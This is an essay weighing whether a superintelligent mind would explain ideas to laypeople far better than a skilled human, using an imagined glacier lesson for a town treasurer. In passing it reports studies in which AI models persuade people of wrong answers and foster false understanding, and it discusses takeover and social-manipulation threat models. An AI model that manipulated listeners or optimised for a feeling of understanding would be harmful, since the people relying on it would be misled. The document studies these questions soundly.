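# Whether a much more capable mind would explain its ideas to ordinary people much better than a clever human does

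## What it means to explain better

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a mind would presumably find ideas that people have missed. People who write about superintelligence disagree about whether it would also be much better than humans at explaining those ideas to listeners without special training in the subject.

Some glaciers lie almost still for decades and then slide forward at many times their usual speed. Suppose a system is the first to work out why, and its account is correct. It has one hour to explain this account to the treasurer of a town below such a glacier, an intelligent woman who has studied no physics since school. A good human populariser, who has mastered the same account, has an hour with another treasurer just like her. How much better off would the system's listener be at the end than the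 populariser's?

That depends on what counts as better off. The treasurer might understand the account, in the sense that she can use it. She might believe it, or act on it, say by voting to move the road. Or she might be able to check it, which means telling a sound claim about the glacier from an unsound one. She can easily do some of these without the others. For example, she may believe the account only because the speaker sounds like an expert, or follow every step and still doubt a premise. Explanation is meant to leave the listener able to use or rederive the idea, whether or not she agrees with it, while persuasion is meant to get her to believe or act, whether or not she understands more.

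### How researchers measure the four outcomes

Educational psychologists measure understanding with problems that the lesson did not contain. *The effect of signaling in dependence on the extraneous cognitive load* uses the psychologist Richard Mayer's definitions, which separate retention (remembering what a text stated) from transfer (using it to solve new problems) and equate only transfer with understanding. A school test on lightning in *More Attractive or More Interactive?* includes the retention question "How does lightning form?" and the transfer question "Why are there sometimes clouds but no lightning in the sky?", which pupils have to work out from the mechanism.

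Transfer comes in degrees. In *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, near transfer meant treating patients with new stories who needed the same treatment as the patients in the worked examples, while far transfer meant solving problems of a different kind. For the treasurer, near transfer might be forecasting for another glacier on the same sort of bed, and far transfer might be judging whether a landslide could behave similarly.

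Writers for lay readers often use an easier test: whether the listener could summarize what she has heard. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, a piece on presenting specialist ideas to laypeople, recommends that the writer simply imagine that summary. But summarizing an idea fluently is closer to remembering it than to being able to apply it to new problems, and an imagined summary is only as good as the writer's knowledge of the audience.

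Belief is easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average agreement afterwards and that of a control group who had chatted about something neutral. This measure doesn't depend on whether the new belief is true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had language models argue for right or wrong answers to questions of science, logic and probability. When participants never learned which answers were right, a model that had always given wrong advice persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a model that had always given right advice. Jones and colleagues found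 only limited evidence that persuaders are more effective when they argue for the truth.

Whether people act should be measured separately from whether their attitudes change. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) counted participants as having signed a petition only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and clicked to sign. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effect on attitudes had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (r = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Across eight persuasion strategies in a second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but on this evidence attitude scores should not be used to infer action.

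It is hard to test whether an explanation helps a listener check an answer, because a listener who can solve the problem alone doesn't need the explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, therefore recruited high-school graduates to judge AI answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that should have been too hard for them. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned money for each correct judgment. When shown only the answer, they accepted 61% of the right ones and, going by the paper's figures, about 53% of the wrong ones. An explanation that argued for the answer raised both rates, to 75% and about 58%. With arguments for and against, they accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. Each condition had only 25 people, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Measuring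 both rates is still useful, because it can show whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes them accept more of both.

Other experiments have mostly found that explanations make people rely more on AI without improving their judgment. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people verifying AI answers relied on them more when a language model supplied explanations, and became worse at spotting the wrong ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations also raised reliance on the AI without making decisions more accurate on average.

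### Why the feeling of understanding is not enough

The treasurer's own answer would be poor evidence of whether she understood, though asking her would be the simplest test. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) showed 149 trainee primary-school teachers, most of whom had little background in physics, one of two videos on force. The videos had the same narrator and drawings, and each ran a little over two minutes. One correctly explained that force makes an object accelerate, while the other taught that a moving object stores force and stops once the force runs out.

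Viewers of the correct video and viewers of the wrong one were about equally convinced that their video was sound and that they had understood it, with ratings of 1.71 and 1.66 on a five-point scale where 1 is the strongest conviction. On a knowledge test scored from 0 to 1, viewers of the correct video averaged 0.63. Viewers of the wrong one averaged 0.50, barely up from 0.48 before watching, and their misconception score rose from 0.34 to 0.65. The wrong lesson matched everyday experience (a bicycle does stop when the rider stops pedalling), which may be why it felt so clear. A less intuitive falsehood might not have been as convincing.

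Part of the trouble is that people seldom test their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil had people rate how well they understood things like zips and can openers, write out step by step how a few of them work, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one reason is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. For example, someone who can pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may feel that she understands Bluetooth.

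In the petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants also reported learning more in the conditions that shifted their attitudes more (r = 0.87 in one experiment and 0.85 in the other). In policy conversations run by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a sense of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) grew more confident when they saw an AI's explanation as well as its answer, but they were right 48.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after seeing only the answer. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a gain in perceived understanding among 128 people who received explanations of visualisations, but these other results suggest that such a gain is weak evidence by itself that anyone understood more.

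### Skill ceiling and headroom

How far the system could beat the populariser also depends on how well anyone could explain. A skill ceiling is the level of performance beyond which more ability brings little or no gain. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question the common assumption that a superintelligence would have ample headroom in virtually every domain, and describe two ways headroom can be small.

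One reason a much more capable mind might do no better than people at a task is that the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. An adult who has spent an afternoon on tic-tac-toe can force at least a draw every time, so even a superintelligence could not beat her.

The other is that the task is so hard that nobody, however able, can do it well. Heninger and Johnson's example is long-range weather forecasting, where small errors in the starting data grow exponentially, so that after about ten days a simulation does worse than a guess from historical averages. That limit now looks less certain. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of a machine-learning weather model and got forecasts for dates in 2020 that kept some skill out to at least 33 days. They could do this only because they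 already knew what weather had followed, and it is still unclear whether anyone could find such starting conditions in real time. But the result is a reason not to assume that the best performance so far is the best possible.

The warning applies to the treasurer's hour too. If good popularisers already left listeners like her able to solve nearly every transfer problem, explaining would resemble tic-tac-toe, with little room for a more capable player to do better. If they leave her able to solve only a few, either an hour may be too short for any speaker to do better, or human speakers may not be very good at explaining. We cannot tell which from human scores alone, because the scores would look the same in both cases until a better explainer was tested. A speaker might also have little room to improve on human explanation but a good deal of room to improve on human persuasion. Any limit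 on what a speaker can achieve in an hour need not apply to a year of lessons.

### Better ideas, better words, more words, more listeners

A more capable speaker may have better ideas, choose better words, deliver more words in the same time, or serve more listeners at once. Only choosing better words is explanatory skill in the narrow sense, so even a clear win for the system would not prove that it explains better.

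Choosing words includes choosing the phrasing, the order of the steps, the examples and analogies, and what to leave out. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* describes the work as turning a fine-grained model of the subject into a coarse-grained one, filtering out what is extraneous, and mapping the rest onto the listener's own picture of the world. For that the speaker needs a listener model, which is whatever he knows or infers about what she already knows, misunderstands and can follow. Depending on what he leaves out, the treasurer may be able to answer some transfer questions and not others, so a skilled speaker drops the details she will not need.

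The glacier case gives the populariser the system's own account, so that both explain the same ideas. Otherwise the system could look like the better explainer merely because its ideas were truer. The line between better ideas and better words is not perfectly sharp. If the system finds a simpler derivation of the same conclusion, that is a new idea, but its main use is in explaining. It seems fair to count it as better words, provided the listener ends up with the same idea.

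Throughput, the amount of content a speaker gets across in a given time, is easy to mistake for eloquence. In policy conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite competitive debaters wrote about 54 and took around 95 seconds. The AI moved opinion 4.1 percentage points further than debaters who had trained against it. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The study measured attitudes rather than understanding, and its persuaders were commercial models far short of superintelligence, so it leaves open how well a far more capable mind would choose its words. But it does show that a speaker can be more persuasive just by delivering more content. It is less clear that more content would help the treasurer understand, because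 she can use it only as fast as she can absorb it.

A system that could hold a million conversations at once might leave the public far better informed than any populariser could, even if each conversation were no better than an hour with him. Many of those listeners would otherwise have had no tutor at all. That would be a large practical benefit, but it would come from scale and would not answer the question about the treasurer's hour.

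There are three main views on that question. The first is that the listener's speed, memory and prior knowledge limit explanation so much that a superintelligence would do little better than a clever person. The second is that a far abler mind would model its listener much better and find shorter ways to explain the same idea. One might expect this if explaining is a rich domain, meaning one with too many possible moves for a less capable mind to survey. The third is that people could not understand some ideas however they were explained. The physicist David Deutsch denies this, calling people universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained.

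## The view that explanation has a low ceiling

Those who think that the listener sets the limit would expect the treasurer to be only a little better off after an hour with the system than after an hour with the populariser. Applied to explanation, their reasoning goes like this:

1. The listener does most of the work of understanding.
2. Her intake rate (how much new material she can absorb in a given time) and her prior knowledge stay roughly the same during the conversation.
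3. Good human explainers already avoid most of the waste that a speaker can avoid.
4. So extra ability in the speaker buys little.

The closest published arguments are about persuasion and long-range planning. They supply only the general pattern behind step 4, that in some fields being much more intelligent improves results only slightly. Steps 1 to 3 are a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe to reach the same conclusion about explaining ideas to ordinary people.

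The listener plausibly does most of the work of understanding an explanation. If the speaker tells the treasurer that meltwater under the ice reduces friction, she still has to picture the water, connect it with what she knows about slippery surfaces, and remember it when he explains why the water builds up over decades. He can't do any of this for her. It also seems fair to assume that she stays much the same listener throughout one hour.

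The claim that good explainers waste little is much less certain. One reason to believe it would be that humans already communicate about as well as anything could. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a speculative post about how far AI might surpass us, suggests that people may be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates and owe most of their lead to language, a one-off gain that AI might not be able to repeat. A commenter on the post describes, but does not endorse, the argument that humans are "near the top of the communication sigmoid". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that flattens at the top, so someone near the top has little left to gain.

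Another commenter in the same discussion thinks the opposite. He argues that humans took over the world as soon as they were barely able to, so whatever gave them their advantage is probably still primitive. He expects AI systems to pass on knowledge far better, for example by copying or merging minds. But the treasurer can learn only through words and pictures, so machines might communicate superbly with one another and still explain glaciers to her no better than the populariser does. The evolutionary point does give some reason to think human speakers could explain better, since a species that has only recently begun to explain science is unlikely to have perfected it.

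### Dogs, children and chief executives

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a more general case for diminishing returns in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing*, where they argue against the scenario in which AI systems take control from humanity by out-planning it. They accept that future systems will far surpass people in many fields, but expect the advantage to be much larger in some fields than in others. For example, they expect AI to be much better at playing chess than at teaching kindergarten. Kindergarten teachers spend much of the day explaining things, so the example may apply to explanation too, but Barak and Edelman treat it as obvious and give no argument for it.

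Barak and Edelman come closer to the treasurer's case when they discuss "social manipulation", one of several "cognitive superpowers" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks an AI system might develop. They are sceptical, remarking that people who have struggled to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child know how quickly the returns to greater intelligence diminish.

A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI will change the world but won’t take it over by playing* answers that a rock is even harder to convince than a dog. Arguments work only on a mind complex enough to follow them, which rules out rocks and, for most arguments, dogs. The dog is also a poor stand-in for the treasurer, because she shares a language with the system and a dog shares none with us.

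This doesn't answer the example of the child, who understands some of what adults tell him. But the child with the toy already understands that the adult wants it, and just wants to keep it. The dog also has something to lose, so both examples are about overcoming resistance, which is a problem for persuasion. The treasurer has come to find out how the glacier moves and has no reason to resist, so any low ceiling on explaining it to her must come from what she can understand.

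Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that the examples work even for persuasion. Kosoy writes that separating a dog from a bone or a child from a toy is probably not very hard for someone willing to use ruthless intimidation, and that social manipulation has often had enormous effects in history. Another commenter suggests telling the child that the toy is full of monsters, and adds that adults don't think of such methods because they might count as child abuse. If that is right, the adult fails partly because of scruples, and a speaker without them could do better. But intimidation can't make a listener understand glaciers, so this reply supports the possibility of a superhuman persuader more than that of a superhuman explainer.

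These examples also don't compare a more capable speaker with a less capable one facing the same listener, which we would need to do to find out how much extra intelligence helps. A person is clearly better than another dog at getting a bone from a dog, because she can distract it or offer it something it wants more. Her extra intelligence may help less than the size of the difference would suggest, but it still helps.

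Some people are much more persuasive than others, and they often use methods that others can learn. One method is to find the few beliefs that someone's opinion depends on and offer information about those. Many people find this hard to learn, partly because they have to keep several things in mind at once, which should be easier for a more capable mind. Explaining is probably similar, since the populariser has to keep track of the idea, the treasurer's current picture of it and what to say next.

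But a wide spread among people shows only that average speakers are well below the ceiling, and the best might still be close to it. Chess players also differed widely in skill, and machines later beat the best of them easily. Sceptics about superhuman persuasion reply that chess has clear rules and little noise, and that high ceilings are rare elsewhere. They think successful salespeople mostly succeed by finding the right customers and making many attempts.

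Barak and Edelman support their wider claim with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors averaged about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion cited another study of the same data, which found that abler executives ran larger companies and earned more, though the effect was not very large. Edelman, speaking for himself, conceded that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay and that good evidence on the question is hard to find.

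A similar table for popularisers could not settle the treasurer's case. Even if the cleverest people explained no better than fairly clever ones, a mind far more capable than any human might still explain better.

A more useful idea from the same discussion is that extra intelligence helps most with tasks that are hard but possible. Either speaker could explain to the treasurer why ice melts faster in summer, and probably neither could teach her the full mathematics of ice flow in an hour. Explaining why glaciers suddenly surge might fall in between. If so, whether the ceiling is low depends on the idea, and someone who thinks it is low in general has to show that few ideas are hard but possible to explain.

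### Listeners whom nobody can predict

Heninger and Johnson give a reason to doubt that any mind could know exactly how the treasurer would react to each sentence, and so plan the perfect hour in advance. People may be chaotic systems, like the weather, in which small errors soon ruin a forecast. They report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or non-chaotically, and that it is unsettled which dominates in the brain as a whole. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If a superintelligence can't predict how someone will respond, it will find it harder to manipulate that person.

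Far greater intelligence might not let a speaker forecast a listener's reactions much further ahead. Suppose the error in the speaker's picture of the listener starts at size *e* and doubles every *d* minutes. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, which takes *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) minutes. A better speaker starts with a smaller *e*, but this lengthens the forecast only logarithmically. If the error doubled every minute (an invented figure), a speaker who knew the treasurer's state of mind a thousand times more precisely could forecast her reactions only about ten minutes further ahead.

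Heninger and Johnson apply this to manipulation, and extending it to explanation is a further step. A teacher seldom needs to know exactly what a listener will think. Knowing which misunderstandings are likely is usually enough. For example, a speaker can plan around the misconception about force that Kulgemeyer and Wittwer tested without forecasting any particular listener's train of thought. Heninger and Johnson also note that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict its path, and that a superintelligence could be better at this than we are.

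A speaker also doesn't have to predict far ahead if he can keep checking. An expert pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after twenty bounces, but she watches it, tries to keep it out of the parts of the table where she has no control, and hits it when it comes within reach. Similarly, the populariser can ask the treasurer a question, notice that she has confused friction with weight, and go back. If an error doubles every minute and the speaker checks for it and corrects it every two minutes, it grows only fourfold between checks.

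An explainer can check what a listener understands only while the conversation lasts. Unpredictability is therefore a bigger obstacle to controlling how the treasurer votes next month than to helping her understand the glacier by the end of the hour. But an ordinary populariser can ask questions too. If frequent checking is enough to keep an explanation on course, the system gains less from being able to predict listeners far ahead. Its advantage would have to come from learning more from each answer than the populariser does.

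Kosoy raises a different objection to arguments from chaos in response to Barak and Edelman's claims about long-term planning. She argues that the standard results are about systems that stay within a bounded range, where information about the starting point eventually becomes worthless. Wealth and technology don't behave like that, because they accumulate over long periods. Learning also accumulates, at least over an hour. Once the treasurer has grasped why water under the ice reduces friction, the speaker can usually build on that without worrying about exactly how she got there.

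Barak replied that one can separate the predictable part of a situation from the noise, and that a relatively simple rule is the best guide to the predictable part in the long run. Kosoy found this suspect without a more rigorous argument. In the treasurer's case, Barak's reply would mean that a few rules of thumb about what laypeople know are nearly as useful as a detailed model of the listener. That would support the view that explanation has a low ceiling, because good popularisers already have such rules. Experiments that compare tailored explanations with standard ones could test this.

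### Why the skill might be hard to train

Even if much better explanations exist, a system might have trouble learning to produce them. Language models learn about people mostly from text and from ratings of their answers. This may teach them to predict what people will say, but it gives them little practice at changing what a particular person understands. To provide that practice, a developer would need many human listeners or a substitute, such as other AI systems playing the listener.

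Practising explanations on human listeners is slow and expensive. A million one-hour lessons would take up 500 years of one person's working time, at 2,000 hours a year. AI listeners would be much cheaper. But a model trained on a lot of physics may not get confused where the treasurer would, so a speaker who practised on it could become good at explaining things to models.

Barak and Edelman describe why games are much easier to learn by trial and error. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, had few legal moves to choose from and could return to the same position to try a different move. Nobody can return the treasurer to the state she was in before the first explanation, so the developer has to find another listener like her, who will differ from her in ways nobody has measured.

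Long lessons make this worse. Barak and Edelman point out that if a system gets a reward only at the end of a series of actions, and each action may lead to a dead end, its chance of getting a useful signal falls exponentially with the length of the series. For example, if each of 60 steps in a lesson carried a 5% risk of losing the listener for good, only about 5% of lessons would reach the end. A developer could partly avoid this by testing listeners after every few steps, but that would take more of the listeners' time.

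Chatbots' conversations with ordinary people, though enormous in number, would not be enough to teach a system to explain well. The records can show which explanations tend to end with users writing that they understand, but viewers of the wrong physics video felt that they understood about as strongly as viewers of the correct one. A system trained on such remarks might get very good at making people feel that they understand. To learn to explain, it would need data on whether people could solve new problems afterwards. A tutoring service that sets its pupils exercises would collect this routinely, so the shortage of such data is probably less severe than it looks from chat records alone.

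It is also possible that general ability brings social skill without much practice. Hackenburg and colleagues found that commercial AI models matched elite debaters at changing people's opinions in conversation, even when limited to roughly human length and speed. Lack of practice has evidently not kept models below expert human level at persuasion, though it may still keep them from going far beyond it. Their skill at persuasion also doesn't show how well they explain.

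Scarce feedback would make it harder for a system to learn to explain things better, but it would not limit how good an explanation can be. It could be a lasting obstacle for systems that learn mainly by trial and error, but less of one for a system that could work out how to explain things from a good understanding of how people learn.

### How much a flawless speaker could gain

Suppose the system somehow gets all the practice it needs and never wastes a word. How much sooner would the treasurer understand? A toy model gives a rough idea. Let *n* be the number of new steps she has to take in, *r* the number of steps she can absorb per hour, and *f* the share of the talk that is useful to her. The rest goes on things she already knows, digressions and misunderstandings that the speaker has to clear up. The time she needs is then

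*T* = *n* / (*r* × *f*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the account of the glacier takes 60 new steps, she can absorb 30 an hour, and half of what the populariser tells her is useful. She then needs 60 / (30 × 0.5) = 4 hours. With a flawless speaker, *f* is 1 and she needs 2 hours. No speaker, however intelligent, can get below 2 hours without changing *n* or *r*. The largest possible gain over the populariser is therefore a factor of 1/*f*, which is 2 here.

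The height of the ceiling therefore depends on how much time good explainers waste. If 80% of the populariser's hour were useful, a flawless speaker would be only 1.25 times as fast, but if only 10% were useful, a flawless speaker would be ten times as fast and the ceiling would not be low. Some of the apparent waste may be necessary, because listeners miss things and may need to hear an idea twice or have a moment to think. Even the best possible speaker might therefore not reach an *f* of 1.

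In this model, returns also diminish without disappearing. Raising *f* from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the treasurer's time from 4 hours to 2 hours 40 minutes, a saving of 80 minutes. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 saves only another 40 minutes.

A small gain in speed can still make a large difference when time is short. Suppose the account took only 20 steps, so that the populariser would need 80 minutes and the flawless speaker 40. If the treasurer has exactly one hour and has to follow every step before she can use the idea, she will be able to use it only if she hears it from the flawless speaker. A test of transfer at the end of the hour might then show a huge difference between the speakers, even though one is only twice as fast as the other. With 60 steps, neither would finish in time, and the same test might show no difference.

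The model's weakest assumption is that *r* depends only on the listener and *n* only on the idea. The speaker has some influence on *r*, because people absorb less when they are bored or lost, and may have much more on *n*. If the system found an analogy that let the treasurer reach the same understanding in 15 steps, and wasted nothing, she would need half an hour. That is an eighth of the time she would need with the populariser's 60 steps, although she absorbs new steps no faster.

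Some ideas may have no short explanation. Barak and Edelman describe a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that. The only explanation of why the move is good may be an exponentially large tree of moves, which would be too long for a listener to get through however it was worded.

Other ideas are far easier to teach than to find. Barak and Edelman mention quantum mechanics, which took several scientific revolutions to discover and which universities now teach to undergraduates whose brains are no better than those of the ancient Greeks. Those students have had years of preparation, so they are hardly a lay audience, but they show that a listener can reach an idea by a much shorter path than its discoverers took. The argument from a fixed intake rate to a low ceiling therefore needs a premise missing from the four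 steps, which is that good popularisers already take nearly the shortest path a lay listener could follow. Nobody knows how short that path is for the glacier, or for most other ideas.

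## The view that a far abler mind would explain far better

Someone can accept that the treasurer absorbs new steps at a fixed rate and still expect the system to explain far better than the populariser, if they think good popularisers use many more steps than necessary. Human speakers often misjudge what their listeners know, try only a handful of explanations before settling on one, and usually teach a subject in the form in which they learned it.

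### How badly people misjudge their listeners

Some evidence that humans could explain better comes from the curse of knowledge, the difficulty people have in imagining not knowing something they know. The best-known demonstration is an experiment in Elizabeth Newton's 1990 Stanford psychology dissertation, *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions*. One person tapped the rhythm of a famous song on a table, and another tried to name the song. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, the tappers chose from 25 songs such as "Happy Birthday to You", and the listeners recognised only three of the 120 songs tapped (2.5%). The tappers had expected them to recognise about half, according to an article in Gizmodo.

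A tapper can hardly help hearing the tune in his head as he knocks, while the listener hears only the knocks. So the experiment shows how much a speaker can overestimate what he is getting across. It doesn't show that a better tapper could have reached 50%, because the knocks carry no melody even if the tapper knows the listener is lost. To do much better, the tapper would have to change the message, for example by knocking out the title in a number code, with one knock for A and two for B. That would break the rules of Newton's game, but the system is free to change how it presents the glacier.

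The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar mistake in explaining ideas in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). He thinks people systematically underestimate inferential distance, which the reference entry *Inferential Distance* defines as the number of steps or concepts a listener still needs before she can follow the speaker's point. In the failed explanations he sees, the speaker has usually gone back one step when he needed to go back two or more.

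His example is a biologist who defends evolution by saying that it is the simplest explanation. This works on a physicist, who has learned from the history of science to take simplicity very seriously. Someone without that background finds the remark only mildly interesting, and may decide that the biologist is too arrogant to consider alternatives. The biologist may decide that the listener is an idiot. If they blame each other, neither learns which step was missing, and the biologist will probably make the same mistake with the next listener.

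Yudkowsky suggests an evolutionary reason. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people who shared all their general knowledge, so a speaker almost never had to explain more than one new concept at a time. This is speculation, but it suggests that humans may not be close to the limit of skill at taking a listener through a dozen unfamiliar steps, which our ancestors would rarely have had to do. That could be so even if, as is commonly argued, humans must already be close to the limit of persuasion because persuading others has long affected how many children people had.

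The essay on lay arguments, which recommends imagining a listener's summary, gives recent examples of specialists misjudging their audience when explaining the risks of AI to the public. One text compared humans facing advanced AI to orangutans facing humans. It described an orangutan using a stick to "control" juice, and asked whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The essay's author thought this use of "control" would mean nothing to outsiders and found the question needlessly abstract. The rewritten version instead asks whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

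Another example was a poster meant to contrast AI that does one task, such as playing chess, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do many different tasks. The author's partner found it confusing and thought it made AGI look like an AI that builds a chess AI. The poster showed something an AGI could do but didn't convey its main feature, versatility.

Readers of the essay couldn't agree on what laypeople would understand either. One preferred a rewrite by the language model Claude to the author's own because the author's used "outputs", which this reader took for programming jargon. Another replied that "output" is a common word outside programming. A drama teacher guessed that only about 10 of the 100 people the teacher regularly dealt with would understand the improved examples with 20 seconds of attention. These are all impressions, and the author acknowledges that the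 advice wasn't rigorously tested. But people who had thought about AI risk for years evidently found it hard to predict whether a stranger would understand even a word like "output".

But one outsider's reaction was enough to expose the problem with the poster. Any human can avoid mistakes like that by asking a listener, and good popularisers presumably do. The curse of knowledge is therefore good evidence that most experts explain badly, but weaker evidence about the best popularisers, whom the system would have to beat.

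### What an abler speaker could do differently

A more accurate model of the listener would help most directly. Suppose the treasurer's possible misunderstandings about ice fall into 64 equally likely patterns. A speaker who asks about one pattern at a time will need about 32 questions on average to find hers, but only six yes-or-no questions are needed if each one splits the remaining patterns in half, because 2⁶ = 64. To find such questions, the speaker has to see what many different misunderstandings have in common, and a more capable mind should be better at that.

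But even the most intelligent speaker would need at least six yes-or-no questions on average in this example, because each answer can at best halve the possibilities. If the populariser manages with ten, the system saves only four. Open questions could give it a larger advantage. When the treasurer explains in her own words why she thinks ice slides, a single answer may reveal several misunderstandings, and the system might notice some that the populariser would miss.

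It would also help to predict how a listener will react to an explanation. Heninger and Johnson's argument about chaos suggests that such prediction has limits. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts this but points out that humans may be far from those limits. In a forecasting tournament on world events, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, and most of the best had no special expertise in the subjects. The result shows that some people can see much further ahead than others even where prediction is notoriously hard, though world events are very different from a listener's train of thought.

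Sotala also reviews research on expertise, which finds that people need practice with quick, clear feedback to become experts. He reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau that puts weather forecasters and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and counsellors and clinical psychologists among those who perform badly. Popularisers seem closer to the counsellors, because someone who gives a lecture or publishes a book seldom finds out what a particular listener or reader could do with the idea a week later. So even very experienced popularisers may have learned much less about explaining than they could have.

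The system would also need feedback, and one proposal is that it could get this by practising on simulated listeners. Sotala describes how a firefighter might imagine different ways of fastening a rescue harness and reject those that would put dangerous force on the person wearing it. A populariser can do something similar when he imagines how the treasurer would react to a sentence. The system might test thousands of complete lessons this way and give her only the one that worked best in simulation.

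Suppose explanations vary in quality along a bell curve, and the speaker can judge them perfectly. On average, the best of 10 random candidates will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. More searching keeps helping, but going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds only about as much as going from one to 10.

A real speaker can't judge perfectly. If *c* is the correlation between an explanation's success in simulation and its success with the treasurer, the expected gain from searching shrinks to *c* times those figures, assuming that errors in the simulation also follow a bell curve. With a *c* of 0.3, the candidate chosen from a million would be only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, slightly worse than the best of ten judged perfectly. With a *c* of 0.9, it would be about 4.4 above the mean. A huge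 search therefore helps much more when the speaker has an accurate model of the listener.

If the simulation is inaccurate, the system is also likely to choose an explanation that the simulation overrates, because a higher rating makes an explanation more likely to be picked. If the simulation mostly predicts how convinced the treasurer will feel, for example, the system may choose an explanation as convincing and as wrong as the false video about force. The system could partly guard against this by giving her a short problem halfway through the hour and trying a different explanation if she got it wrong.

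A system that knew far more subjects than the populariser would have better analogies to choose from. He can only compare the glacier with things he knows about. He might choose a toilet cistern, which fills slowly and empties all at once. The treasurer already understands cisterns, so she grasps the slow build-up and the sudden release together. The system might think of something closer to how the glacier works, or closer to her own job, such as a debt that grows unnoticed until the creditor demands payment.

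Analogies also suggest things that aren't true. A cistern empties at the same water level every time, so the treasurer might conclude that the glacier will surge at regular intervals. A speaker with more analogies to choose from has a better chance of finding one without such a flaw, or at least one whose flaw he can correct in a sentence. But someone has probably already found a very good analogy for any idea that people have taught for generations, and any populariser can borrow it. The system would have a bigger advantage in explaining a new idea, such as its own account of the glacier.

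The system would also have unlimited patience. It could explain friction for the twentieth time as carefully as the first, though this would matter more in a year of lessons than in a single hour, which is too short for twenty attempts. In the treasurer's case, patience would mostly help with preparation. Nobody would pay a populariser to spend a year preparing an hour's talk for one town treasurer, but a fast enough system could put that much thought into it before she sat down. Some of that advantage would come from cheap labour rather than greater ability, since a populariser with a year to prepare would presumably do better too.

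### Reorganising the subject

The largest gains may come from reorganising the subject so that the listener has fewer new steps to learn. In the toy model, a flawless speaker needs two hours to teach the treasurer 60 steps. Cutting *n* from 60 to 20 reduces that time to 40 minutes. Even the populariser, who wastes half his talk, would need only 80 minutes to teach the shorter version, which is less than a flawless speaker needs for all 60 steps.

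The change from Roman to positional numerals is a popular example of such a reorganisation. In *Afterword*, the mathematician and educator Seymour Papert imagines researchers who accept money to study how to teach Roman numerals better. He asks whether they should first have checked for a better system to teach.

In Roman numerals, 23 × 12 is XXIII × XII. One way to work it out is to multiply each symbol in the first number by each symbol in the second, which takes 5 × 3 = 15 small multiplications. They give two Cs, seven Xs and six Is. Replacing five of the Xs with an L and five of the Is with a V gives CCLXXVI, or 276. Positional notation takes only four single-digit multiplications: 23 × 2 is 46 and 23 × 10 is 230, which add up to 276. For 38 × 27, the Roman method takes 35 small multiplications, and the positional method still takes four. A brilliant teacher could make the Roman method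 easier to follow, but the pupils would still have to do all 35 multiplications.

This comparison is a little unfair to the Romans. Their small multiplications are easy (X times I is X), whereas anyone using positional numerals first has to memorise the multiplication table up to 9 × 9. *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (2008) modelled addition and multiplication in both systems step by step and concluded that the two are computationally similar, with complicated trade-offs. The paper acknowledges that many people dispute this. World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math* says that nobody did arithmetic with written Roman numerals. People calculated by moving counters on a board, with methods much like modern ones, and used the numerals to write down the result.

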